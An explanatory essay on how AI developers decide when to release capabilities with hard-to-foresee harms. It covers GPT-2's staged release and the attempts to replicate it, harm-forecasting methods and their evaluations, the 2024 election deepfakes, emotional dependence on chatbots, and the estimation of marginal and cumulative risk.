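# Deciding when to release AI capabilities whose harms to society are hard to foresee

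## What a release decision is: the case of GPT-2

The developer of a new AI system must decide whether anyone else gets it, in what form and when. Release means making an AI capability available outside the team that built it. A developer can do this by publishing a paper that explains how to build the system, by sharing the code or the trained model, or by offering a hosted service or a finished product. The developer usually has to choose before anyone knows what people will do with the system, and some of the choices are permanent.

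For years, machine learning researchers shared everything by default so that others could check the work and build on it. The law professor Crootof recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that early leaders in the field set this norm deliberately. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory in San Francisco, departed from the norm with GPT-2, a text generator. The same questions about release have since come up with stronger models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026.

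### The model and the fear

GPT-2 is a neural network with 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, only to predict the next word from the words before it. Given an opening, the model continues in the same style. From a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes, it produced a nine-paragraph news story. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, although OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. OpenAI reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

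In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the malicious uses its staff could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of real people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. Five years later, Jack Clark, who had signed the announcement and since moved to Anthropic, conceded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the team had not run enough experiments to support each misuse on the list, and had run none for impersonation. Clark also explained that OpenAI's researchers had watched performance climb as they enlarged the model from about 120 million parameters to 1.5 billion, so they were worried about the successors anyone could build by scaling up GPT-2, as well as about GPT-2 itself.

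OpenAI therefore published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, though it let selected journalists try the full model through an interface. Its staff wrote that they were not sure the decision was right and knew some researchers could reproduce the work. They hoped to limit who would reproduce it first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

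### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", in which a developer opens access in steps, by model size, user group or feature, and uses what happens at each step to plan the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in order of size, smallest first, and let selected partners study the larger versions before they were released.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it | What OpenAI reported at the time |
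|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text | Fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a baseline for detecting them | Many others could already train a similar system |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement, a report on the first six months | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
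| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector | No strong evidence of misuse |

(The first announcement gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million; OpenAI later revised the counts.)

Four research partners examined the models. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with GPT-2. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the model's text after the model was fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of documents).

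Some of the results were worrying. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell work judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it generated propaganda for each ideology.

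OpenAI's detector was also not accurate enough. It was right about 95% of the time, and OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. If a platform carries a million posts and 1% of them are synthetic, a detector that errs on 5% of posts of either kind will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones.

OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model anyway, on November 5. One reason was that in a second Cornell survey, people rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. A weakness of this reasoning is that staged release makes each step small by design, so comparing a model with the previous one will tend to favour releasing it. The full model's gain over the version published in May, which scored 6.07, was more than four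 times as large.

The other reason was that OpenAI had seen no misuse. Its staff had monitored online forums where people might discuss abusing the model, and had sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, who might be motivated by curiosity or ideology. The middle tier was people with enough programming skill to build a malicious product such as a spam tool. The highest tier was advanced persistent threats, the security term for well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state. The staff found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases.

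That finding is limited by where they looked. State agencies do not post their plans on public forums, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The public could also misuse only the weaker versions for most of the nine months.

The November release made GPT-2 an open-weights model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. After such a release, the developer cannot recall the copies and has no reliable way to see how people use them or to stop anyone from fine-tuning the model for a new purpose.

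### Two attempts at a copy

OpenAI's strategy could work only until someone else published an equivalent model, and students tested this within months. Connor Leahy trained a model of the same size using free computing time from a Google research programme. He worked on it for about 200 hours and paid 600 to 800 euros of his own money for other cloud costs. He announced that he would publish the model on July 1, 2019, and invited anyone who disagreed to change his mind.

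Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety, persuaded him to keep the model to himself with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (Leahy, 2019) explains that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers need accepted safety norms before that happens. If they ridicule or punish anyone who delays a release out of caution, the result is a race to the bottom.

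Leahy did not replicate GPT-2, although Crootof and others say he did. In a postscript, *Addendum*, he published figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47, and he judged the copy no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. He therefore gave up little beyond some pride by withholding it. His reasons are still interesting, but the episode is weak evidence that someone with a working model would follow a norm of restraint.

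Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did build a close copy of GPT-2, and they published it in August. They had no earlier experience with language models. Their training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again supplied the computing. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by following links that Reddit users had voted up, as OpenAI had described. OpenAI had withheld the weights and the data, but the method it published was enough to rebuild something close to both.

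*OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gave two reasons for publishing the model. First, a delay protects nobody if an overwhelming number of people could replicate GPT-2, as two beginners had done. Second, the Grover team had shown that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them. The first reason is hard to rebut given the facts of 2019. The second assumes that defenders will make better use of the model than attackers, which the students did not test.

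By November, a model comparable to GPT-2 had been public for more than two months, and OpenAI noted that others had since released larger ones. OpenAI finished its staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of the process.

Several developers followed OpenAI's lead. The Grover team at first held back its largest version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345 million parameter version of its text generator, and the software company Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot. OpenAI also joined a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups. OpenAI found it awkward to talk to the groups that had replicated GPT-2, because this meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems, often without knowing whom to approach.

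### What the critics said

Many researchers reacted with scorn. Some accused OpenAI of frightening people to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a split between people who thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and people who thought it was a publicity stunt. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) summarizes the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

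The online magazine The Gradient published arguments for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. Its open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. It argued that faked photographs did not ruin society because everyone learned that photographs can be fake, and that people would learn the same about text if the tool were common. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that the comparison fails because fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The two sides disagreed mostly about how fast the public adapts, and neither had data on that.

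A more lasting complaint was that restricted publication shuts people out. Crootof pointed out that it favours large institutions over small ones and can concentrate control of a technology in a few hands. OpenAI's sharing agreements eased this problem for four partners but not for anyone else. The Brown team reported that it had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers about details of the model and its evaluation.

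Crootof also saw that a company could exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are holding it back, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did a fair amount of this, which is one of the better things about the case.

Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that much of the dispute came from different beliefs about facts: how bad misuse would be, whether restriction would prevent it, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who found GPT-2 harmless could still support the delay as practice for a later model, a view close to Leahy's final position and to OpenAI's own. But practicing on a harmless model may have drawbacks. Clark came to suspect, though it can't be tested, that the slow release had provoked more replications than an ordinary one would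 have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

### Harms that nobody listed

Far stronger models than GPT-2 are now in general use, some with open weights, so the original fears have been partly tested. Clark wrote in 2024 that everything on OpenAI's list of misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and with less effect than he had expected. The team had asked what a malicious version of OpenAI would do with the model, but few such organisations exist. Abuse spread when simple interfaces let people with no special skill use the technology.

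The cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell sharply. Clark put it at roughly $250 in 2024, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at about $20. Even complete secrecy would have delayed others from training such a model by only a few years.

Clark judged that the most disruptive use of language models by 2024 was the mass production of low-grade writing to earn money online. OpenAI had not listed this use, and it does not fit the category of malicious use. Crootof had warned in 2019 that OpenAI was focusing mainly on deliberate misuse and bias, and that release decisions should consider a wider range of harms.

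Deliberate misuse has an identifiable culprit, such as a fraudster who automates phishing. In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm, as when software misreads a medical scan or an error in a trading algorithm upsets a market. Other harms are diffuse and come from changes in social, political or economic structures. Crootof calls the danger of such harms structural risk. For example, if very many people fill websites with machine-written articles, readers have a harder time finding anything worth reading, even though each person does almost no damage and little wrong.

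This difference affects what a staged release can detect. A developer can look for misuse on forums and commission a proof of concept, as OpenAI did, and can test for many kinds of accident in advance. A diffuse effect appears only with mass use, after the release has happened, so a trial with four research partners could not have shown it.

Unforeseen harm is damage to people or institutions that the developer did not predict, or could not have estimated, at the time of release. The flood of low-grade text was unforeseen because OpenAI did not predict it. Impersonation also counts, because although OpenAI predicted it, the company had no way to estimate when it would come or how large it would be. Clark thinks people in his field are generally poor at predicting the timing, scale and severity even of harms they correctly foresee.

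### The Collingridge dilemma

This difficulty applies to technology in general and is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its social effects to decide what to change or to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

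GPT-2 fits it closely. In February 2019 OpenAI had nearly complete control of the model and knew almost nothing about its consequences. By 2024 Clark could describe the consequences in some detail, but anyone with a few hundred dollars could train an equivalent model.

A developer can never withdraw a published model, but it can publish a withheld one later. Crootof takes this seriously as a reason to wait when in doubt, but does not conclude that developers should always do so. The future uses of any general technology are unknowable, so a strict rule of waiting would block nearly everything, including much that would do good. Developers also learn less by waiting than they might hope, because much of the missing knowledge comes only from use.

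Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer options they can easily correct if they find out they were wrong. By that standard, open weights are the riskiest form of release, since a developer who discovers a harm afterwards can do very little about it. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and in 2020 offered it only through an interface on its own servers. Under this arrangement, called structured access, the developer controls the interface, so it can limit and monitor what people do with the model and cut off their access. Structured access keeps correction possible for longer, but the developer alone decides what needs correcting, and outside researchers can study the model only on the developer's terms.

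## Forecasting harms before release

OpenAI's staff forecast the harms of GPT-2 by writing down the malicious uses they could think of. Researchers have since turned this exercise into a procedure, usually called impact assessment, and built software to help with it. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that these methods produce longer lists of harms, but not that the lists are more accurate forecasts. The best evidence on accuracy comes from comparing past predictions with what happened.

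### Four steps and an example

Most guidance tells a team to identify the uses of its system, then the people each use affects, then what could go wrong for each of them, and finally how bad and how likely each harm is. For example, a company may have built a voice-cloning tool, which copies a person's voice from a short recording and uses it to read any text aloud.

The team starts by considering how the voice tool might be used. *Farsight* (2024), which describes a harm-forecasting tool that Google employees tried out, sorts uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. For the voice tool, an intended use is narrating audiobooks. A high-stakes use is a legitimate one where errors could do serious harm, such as giving a voice to a patient who can no longer speak. An obvious misuse is telephone fraud.

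Forecasters next identify the people a harm could affect, including those who never use the product. Telephone fraud, for example, affects the person whose voice the criminal copies, the relative who answers the call, and the bank that may have to refund the money.

The team then asks what could go wrong for each person. Some harms come from errors. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding these by comparing how well a task needs to be done with how well the system can realistically do it. A voicemail transcript with a few mistakes is still useful, but a court transcript is not. For the voice tool, a mispronounced word matters little in an audiobook, but it could harm a patient who uses a cloned voice to tell a doctor the name of a drug. Saxena and colleagues based their method on 774 AI applications, 261 of them cases of harm. They left out deliberate misuse,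 so the method covers only some of the voice tool's possible harms. Other harms occur when the tool does exactly what its makers intended.

With invented ratings, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Use | Who suffers | What goes wrong | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrating audiobooks | Voice actors | Publishers stop hiring them | High for those who lose work | High |
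| Speaking for a patient | The patient | The tool garbles the name of a drug | High | Low |
| Telephone fraud | A parent | A caller imitates their child and asks for money | High | Low for any one recording, near certain overall |
| Any | The public | People stop believing genuine recordings | Unknown | Unknown |

The fraud entry has two likelihoods because a harm can be rare per use but common overall. If one cloned recording in 100,000 is used for fraud and customers make 10 million recordings a month, about 100 recordings a month are used for fraud. A team that doesn't specify which likelihood it is rating can easily underestimate the risk.

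Entries also have to be specific enough to act on. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) asked teams to assess an imaginary chatbot companion, and told them that "mental health" was too vague a risk but a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was specific enough. Likewise, the voice company can do little about "fraud", whereas "a caller imitates a grandchild who needs bail money" suggests a remedy, such as making customers prove that the voice is theirs.

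### Where the entries come from

A harm taxonomy is a set of categories that a team can use as a checklist. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, use a well-known one by Shelby and colleagues, which has five types:

- Allocative harms are losses of opportunities or resources, such as a voice actor's income.
- Quality-of-service harms fall on groups for whom the system works badly, for example speakers whose accent the tool cannot reproduce.
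- Interpersonal harms damage relationships, privacy or a person's control over their life, as when someone harasses a former partner with a cloned voice.
- Representational harms stereotype or demean a group.
- Social system harms affect institutions or society at large, such as a general loss of trust in recordings.

A taxonomy can remind a team of a type of harm it has overlooked, but the team still has to think of the cases.

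In scenario writing, a researcher collects cases of possible harm by writing a vignette, a short story without an ending, and asking other people to finish it. The AHA! framework creates vignettes systematically from a table called an ethical matrix, with stakeholders in the rows and the system's possible faults in the columns. Each cell becomes a vignette. For a hiring system, people given one of these vignettes imagine being a good applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected, and describe the harm. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) gave such vignettes both to crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and to the language model GPT-3. Tantalaki and colleagues also combine human answers with a model's, and argue that experts working alone may identify a narrower range of harms because lay people notice everyday consequences that experts miss.

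Groups can write scenarios together. In the Futures Wheel, one of the methods that Govers and colleagues tested, participants imagine that the product has become mainstream and ask what happens next. They write the consequences they agree on in a ring around the starting point, then repeat the question for two more rings. For the voice tool, they might write in the first ring that people can cheaply imitate bank customers, in the second that banks stop identifying callers by voice as a result, and in the third that some blind customers then find it harder to reach their accounts.

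Language models can also suggest the uses. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on GPT-4 that lists uses of a technology across 46 fields and classifies each by its risk level under the European Union's AI Act. For facial recognition, the system listed 138 uses. The researchers searched 3 million papers and found no discussion of 16 of them, including identifying illegal loggers and checking the identity of asylum seekers.

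Other tools look up harms that have already happened. Farsight compares the instructions a developer is writing for a language model with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and shows the most similar ones. It also generates further uses, stakeholders and harms, which the developer can edit. *BLIP* (2024) summarises magazine articles about the unwanted effects of technology and sorts them by area of life. One of the articles is about synthetic voices taking work from voice actors, so the voice company would find the harm in the first row of its table there. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a product with 2,034 recorded incidents by comparing features such as the type of technology and the field of use, as well as the wording of the descriptions. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes a hybrid approach,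 in which language models fine-tuned on news reports of harm write new examples.

A team can look up past incidents to prove that a harm is possible, which can help persuade sceptical colleagues, but it cannot find harms this way if nobody has recorded them.

### What the experiments measured

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 98 crowdworkers | Crowd, GPT-3, or both | Similar variety from either alone, more from both | Variety, and whether the harms made sense |
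| Herdel and colleagues | 12 developers, 13 compliance experts | ExploreGen's output against published uses and experts' views | Covered 96% of 75 published uses; experts backed 94.5% of its legal labels | Coverage and agreement |
| *Farsight* | 42 Google employees | Two versions of the tool against a written guide | About 4 more harms with the tool; no clear change in rated likelihood or severity | Number, and raters' opinions |
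| *BLIP* | 9 computer scientists | Memory, then web search, then BLIP | 6.1 harms from memory, 3.9 more from search, 7.0 more from BLIP | Number and variety |
| Govers and colleagues | 54 people in 10 workshops | Teams with and without AI help | Chatbot companion: 96 risks against 80, and more plausible ones. Kidney allocation: 46 against 42, with no clear gain in plausibility | Number, and raters' opinions |
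| Tang and colleagues | 21 people familiar with AI, and GPT-4o as a judge | RiskLens against a plain text search; users' plans before and after | GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 86.2% of pairs; users rated their later plans higher | Relevance in a model's opinion, and users' self-ratings |

None of these studies checked a list against the harms a product later caused, so none measured how well the lists predict harm after a release. The 94.5% in the ExploreGen study is the share of uses for which most of the compliance experts accepted the system's legal category, not an accuracy score. The experts saw the system's answer and reasoning before giving their own, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

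Tang and colleagues came closer when they tried RiskLens on products from the twenty months after its first data set ended. But they tested only whether an incident seemed relevant to a new product, and they used GPT-4o to judge relevance, though it had also labelled the training data. Their study of 21 users had no control group, so the users might have improved their plans simply by thinking about them for longer.

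Raters' opinions are a poor substitute for observed outcomes. In the Farsight study, three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such noisy scores could easily have hidden a real difference in quality.

Some of the gain in variety probably came from having more answers. Buçinca and colleagues collected three answers to each vignette from the crowd and three from GPT-3, so their combined list had twice as many answers as either source alone. But the two sources also emphasized different harms. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities, while the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, reputation and stereotypes.

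The most useful finding may be that the tools change how people think about harms. Before using Farsight, most of the Google employees began with ways the software could malfunction. Afterwards, working without the tool on a new example, they listed 2.4 more harms on average than before, and more employees began with who would use the product and for what. Six of the nine researchers in the BLIP study had considered only harms close to their own research until they saw the catalogue. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of three assessment forms, also concludes that such forms can help people imagine harms.

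Language models seem to help least with the harms that are hardest to foresee. In workshops using GPT-4.1, Govers and colleagues had the impression that the risks people thought of themselves were more systemic and longer-term than the model's suggestions, which were mostly about failures of the AI. GPT-4.1 is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

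### Why forecasts go wrong

Developers tend to imagine users like themselves. The Google employees said the hardest part of the task was picturing how other people would use a feature. One realised they had taken an American view and had never considered that a government might use the tool to monitor phones. In the ExploreGen study, developers rated most uses of facial recognition as only slightly to moderately risky for society, although ExploreGen had classified more than half of them as high-risk or prohibited under the AI Act.

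Many developers also get little practice at foreseeing harms. One told Herdel and colleagues that risk was generally an afterthought, and several of the Google employees had never tried to foresee harms before. Herdel and colleagues cite a study of 32,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. Developers had completed the sections on intended uses and on risks in only 17 to 23% of the cards.

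Even a diligent team cannot list uses that nobody has invented yet. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models, because customers decide how to use them. OpenAI did not foresee that people would use language models to fill websites with cheaply produced text, and more discussion in 2019 might not have helped.

Harm also depends on what other people do. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to predict the results of cancelled school-leaving exams. Buçinca and colleagues recount that 40% of students got lower grades than expected and thousands protested. The government withdrew the grades, and universities then had to cope with unexpected numbers of students. A forecaster would have had to predict each of these reactions. The voice company has the same difficulty, because the damage from fraud depends on how banks identify callers and whether a competitor sells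 a similar tool with fewer checks.

Social harms build up slowly, often without any event that a journalist would report. If people gradually stop trusting recordings, for example, there may never be an incident to put in a database. A team that relies on tools for retrieving incidents will therefore tend to miss this kind of harm.

### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum stressed AI-generated content and the many elections due in that period. An early case seemed to support the forecast. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary that month, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote.

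Later studies found much less damage than the experts had feared. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American election, though it warned that data on voters' behaviour were scarce.

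Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can count only the fakes they spot, but their evidence agrees. Forecasters correctly predicted that people would fake politicians' voices but overestimated how much it would matter. They had concentrated on how easy it was becoming to produce falsehoods, which were already plentiful. A 2023 forecast by the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier did better than the experts' ranking. They had argued that audience demand limited the spread of misinformation, and that AI would not change that demand much.

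Chatbots may yet influence elections by persuading voters in conversation. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements in earlier studies. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which most voters might not do. Cyberattacks and fake sexual images were the kinds of AI misuse that had grown most steeply by mid-2026.

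### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Forecasters had named emotional dependence on chatbots as a harm, but few gave it much weight. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind listed 21 risks from language models, one of which was that users would treat chatbots as human. OpenAI named emotional reliance as a subject for further study in its August 2024 safety report on its model GPT-4o. Nobody had estimated how many people it would affect or when, so for a release decision the harm was still unforeseen.

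In 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

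In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. A test with a few hundred users before release would probably have found one such person or none.

Govers and colleagues held their chatbot workshops in the summer of 2025, too late to count as a forecast, because news outlets were already reporting on harmful attachments. In 2026 researchers were still calling for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new drug.

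Election fakes are easy to imagine because someone malicious makes them and the date of the election is known. A team that looks only for errors and criminals will miss users who become dependent on a product, because the product works and those users are satisfied with it.

### Preparing for several futures

If forecasts are this unreliable, a developer can try to depend on them less. Tantalaki and colleagues describe anticipatory governance, an approach from the social study of science, as encouraging people to explore plausible effects early without claiming to predict them. David Guston, the political scientist most associated with the approach, combines this kind of foresight with public participation and with bringing social scientists into technical work, to prepare for several possible futures.

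The voice company might describe one future in which fraud spreads quickly, another in which actors lose most of their work, and a third in which people stop trusting recordings. It would then work out what to prepare for each. A record of which account made each recording would help victims of fraud, actors whose voices were copied, and journalists trying to check a recording. Other measures can wait for a warning sign, such as a bank reporting its first cases of voice fraud. The company can plan this way without knowing which future is most likely, as long as it keeps control of the tool. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer keep such records or close an account.

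Some campaigners think speculation about harms is itself harmful. Spitfire, a communications firm that advises advocates of AI regulation, argues that technology companies use talk of future robots to distract the public from harms that AI already causes, which weakens pressure for civil rights protections. One of the Google employees in the Farsight study had a similar worry about a tool that lists harms without offering remedies, saying that people have an "empathy quota" and might neglect more useful work.

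In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, reading about AI as a threat to humanity did not make people less concerned about its present harms. But while people can be concerned about many harms at once, an assessment team has limited time to study them. It makes sense for the team to begin with harms that similar products already cause, which it can find quickly in incident databases, and to spend the time this saves on the slow social harms that the databases leave out.

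## Estimating the harm and benefit that release adds

Before releasing a capability, a developer has to estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm the release would add beyond what people could already cause with existing tools and information. If criminals can already clone voices with free software, a company that keeps its own voice-cloning tool private prevents little fraud. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described broad agreement that people should judge the risks of open AI models this way. The developer also has to estimate the benefit the release would add, and whether it would learn enough by waiting to justify the delay.

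### Six steps, applied to fake sexual images

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on the threat modelling that security engineers use. One of its worked examples is altering photographs of real people without their consent to make sexual images.

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know.
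2. Describe the existing risk. People made such images with Photoshop long before generative AI. A Telegram bot using older machine learning methods produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. The software runs on ordinary computers, so nobody can do much to stop people making the images. Social media platforms can limit their spread, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates their removal.
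4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share the result, others need little skill to use it. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but users easily get around the safeguards on an open one. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real cases.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so keeping them out of circulation is not feasible. It is more practical to act against models tuned for this purpose and against people who distribute the images, although encrypted and anonymous channels limit what the law can do.
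6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will still be able to misuse the ones they have already downloaded.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of this misuse. Using the same steps, they rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software security flaws as low. Attackers already had tools for such searches, the team knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the models to find and fix flaws first. The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders much.

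That rating dates from February 2024. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, because it was worried that the model's useful abilities could also be used for harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends repeating the analysis whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, the tools it can use or how it is released.

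Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies often lacked a comparison with existing tools. For example, a language model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet, and two studies found that the models available at the time did not significantly improve access to such information.

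The method covers only deliberate misuse that analysts can name in the first step, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out risks nobody has yet thought of. An analyst using it on GPT-2 would have missed the flood of low-grade articles. The method also provides no way to weigh the added harm against the added benefit, so it cannot settle a release decision alone.

### How small increases add up

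The estimate in the fourth step depends on the baseline that analysts compare the release with. Open image models made fake sexual images much easier to produce than they were with Photoshop, but the next model may add almost nothing to what people can already do with the models they have downloaded.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if each release makes some harm 10% more likely than the last one did, everyone may consider each increase small, but after ten releases the harm is 2.6 times as likely as it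 was at the start.

Medical software has a similar problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes a simulation in which a manufacturer repeatedly submits updates that slightly worsen one measure of accuracy and improve the other by half as much. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, the software ended up significantly worse on both measures. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version prevented the decline. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this decline, so it shows how the decline can happen but not how often it does.

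The number of developers matters too. The online essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that if ten companies each add 1% to a risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and that any company can make its marginal risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps. One reader replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it stops dangerous ones from following. The overall chance of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The reader meant to correct the essay's arithmetic, but the example also shows that a developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is very high.

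One remedy is to measure the risk of each release against a fixed baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open-weights release by comparing it only with earlier ones, because those models have already added to the total risk and nobody can withdraw them. But the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It leaves the choice of baseline open.

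Developers can also set a budget for the total increase. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), a paper on the quality of software updates, suggests this as an alternative to a fixed reference. A budget is harder to apply to social harm, because someone has to measure the harm and divide the budget among competing companies. Tse and colleagues ask only that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increases should change their threshold for release.

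The best defence of the post-AI baseline is that a developer controls only its own release. If an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another one gives up its benefits and prevents little harm. Several companies' safety policies allow them to relax safeguards in this situation. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows that an equivalent model can still add harm. Criminals may not know about the first model or may find it hard to use, and they may be able to do more with both models than with either alone. Accidents also tend to increase with the number of users. A second chatbot that gives bad medical advice will harm more people if it reaches people who did not use the first.

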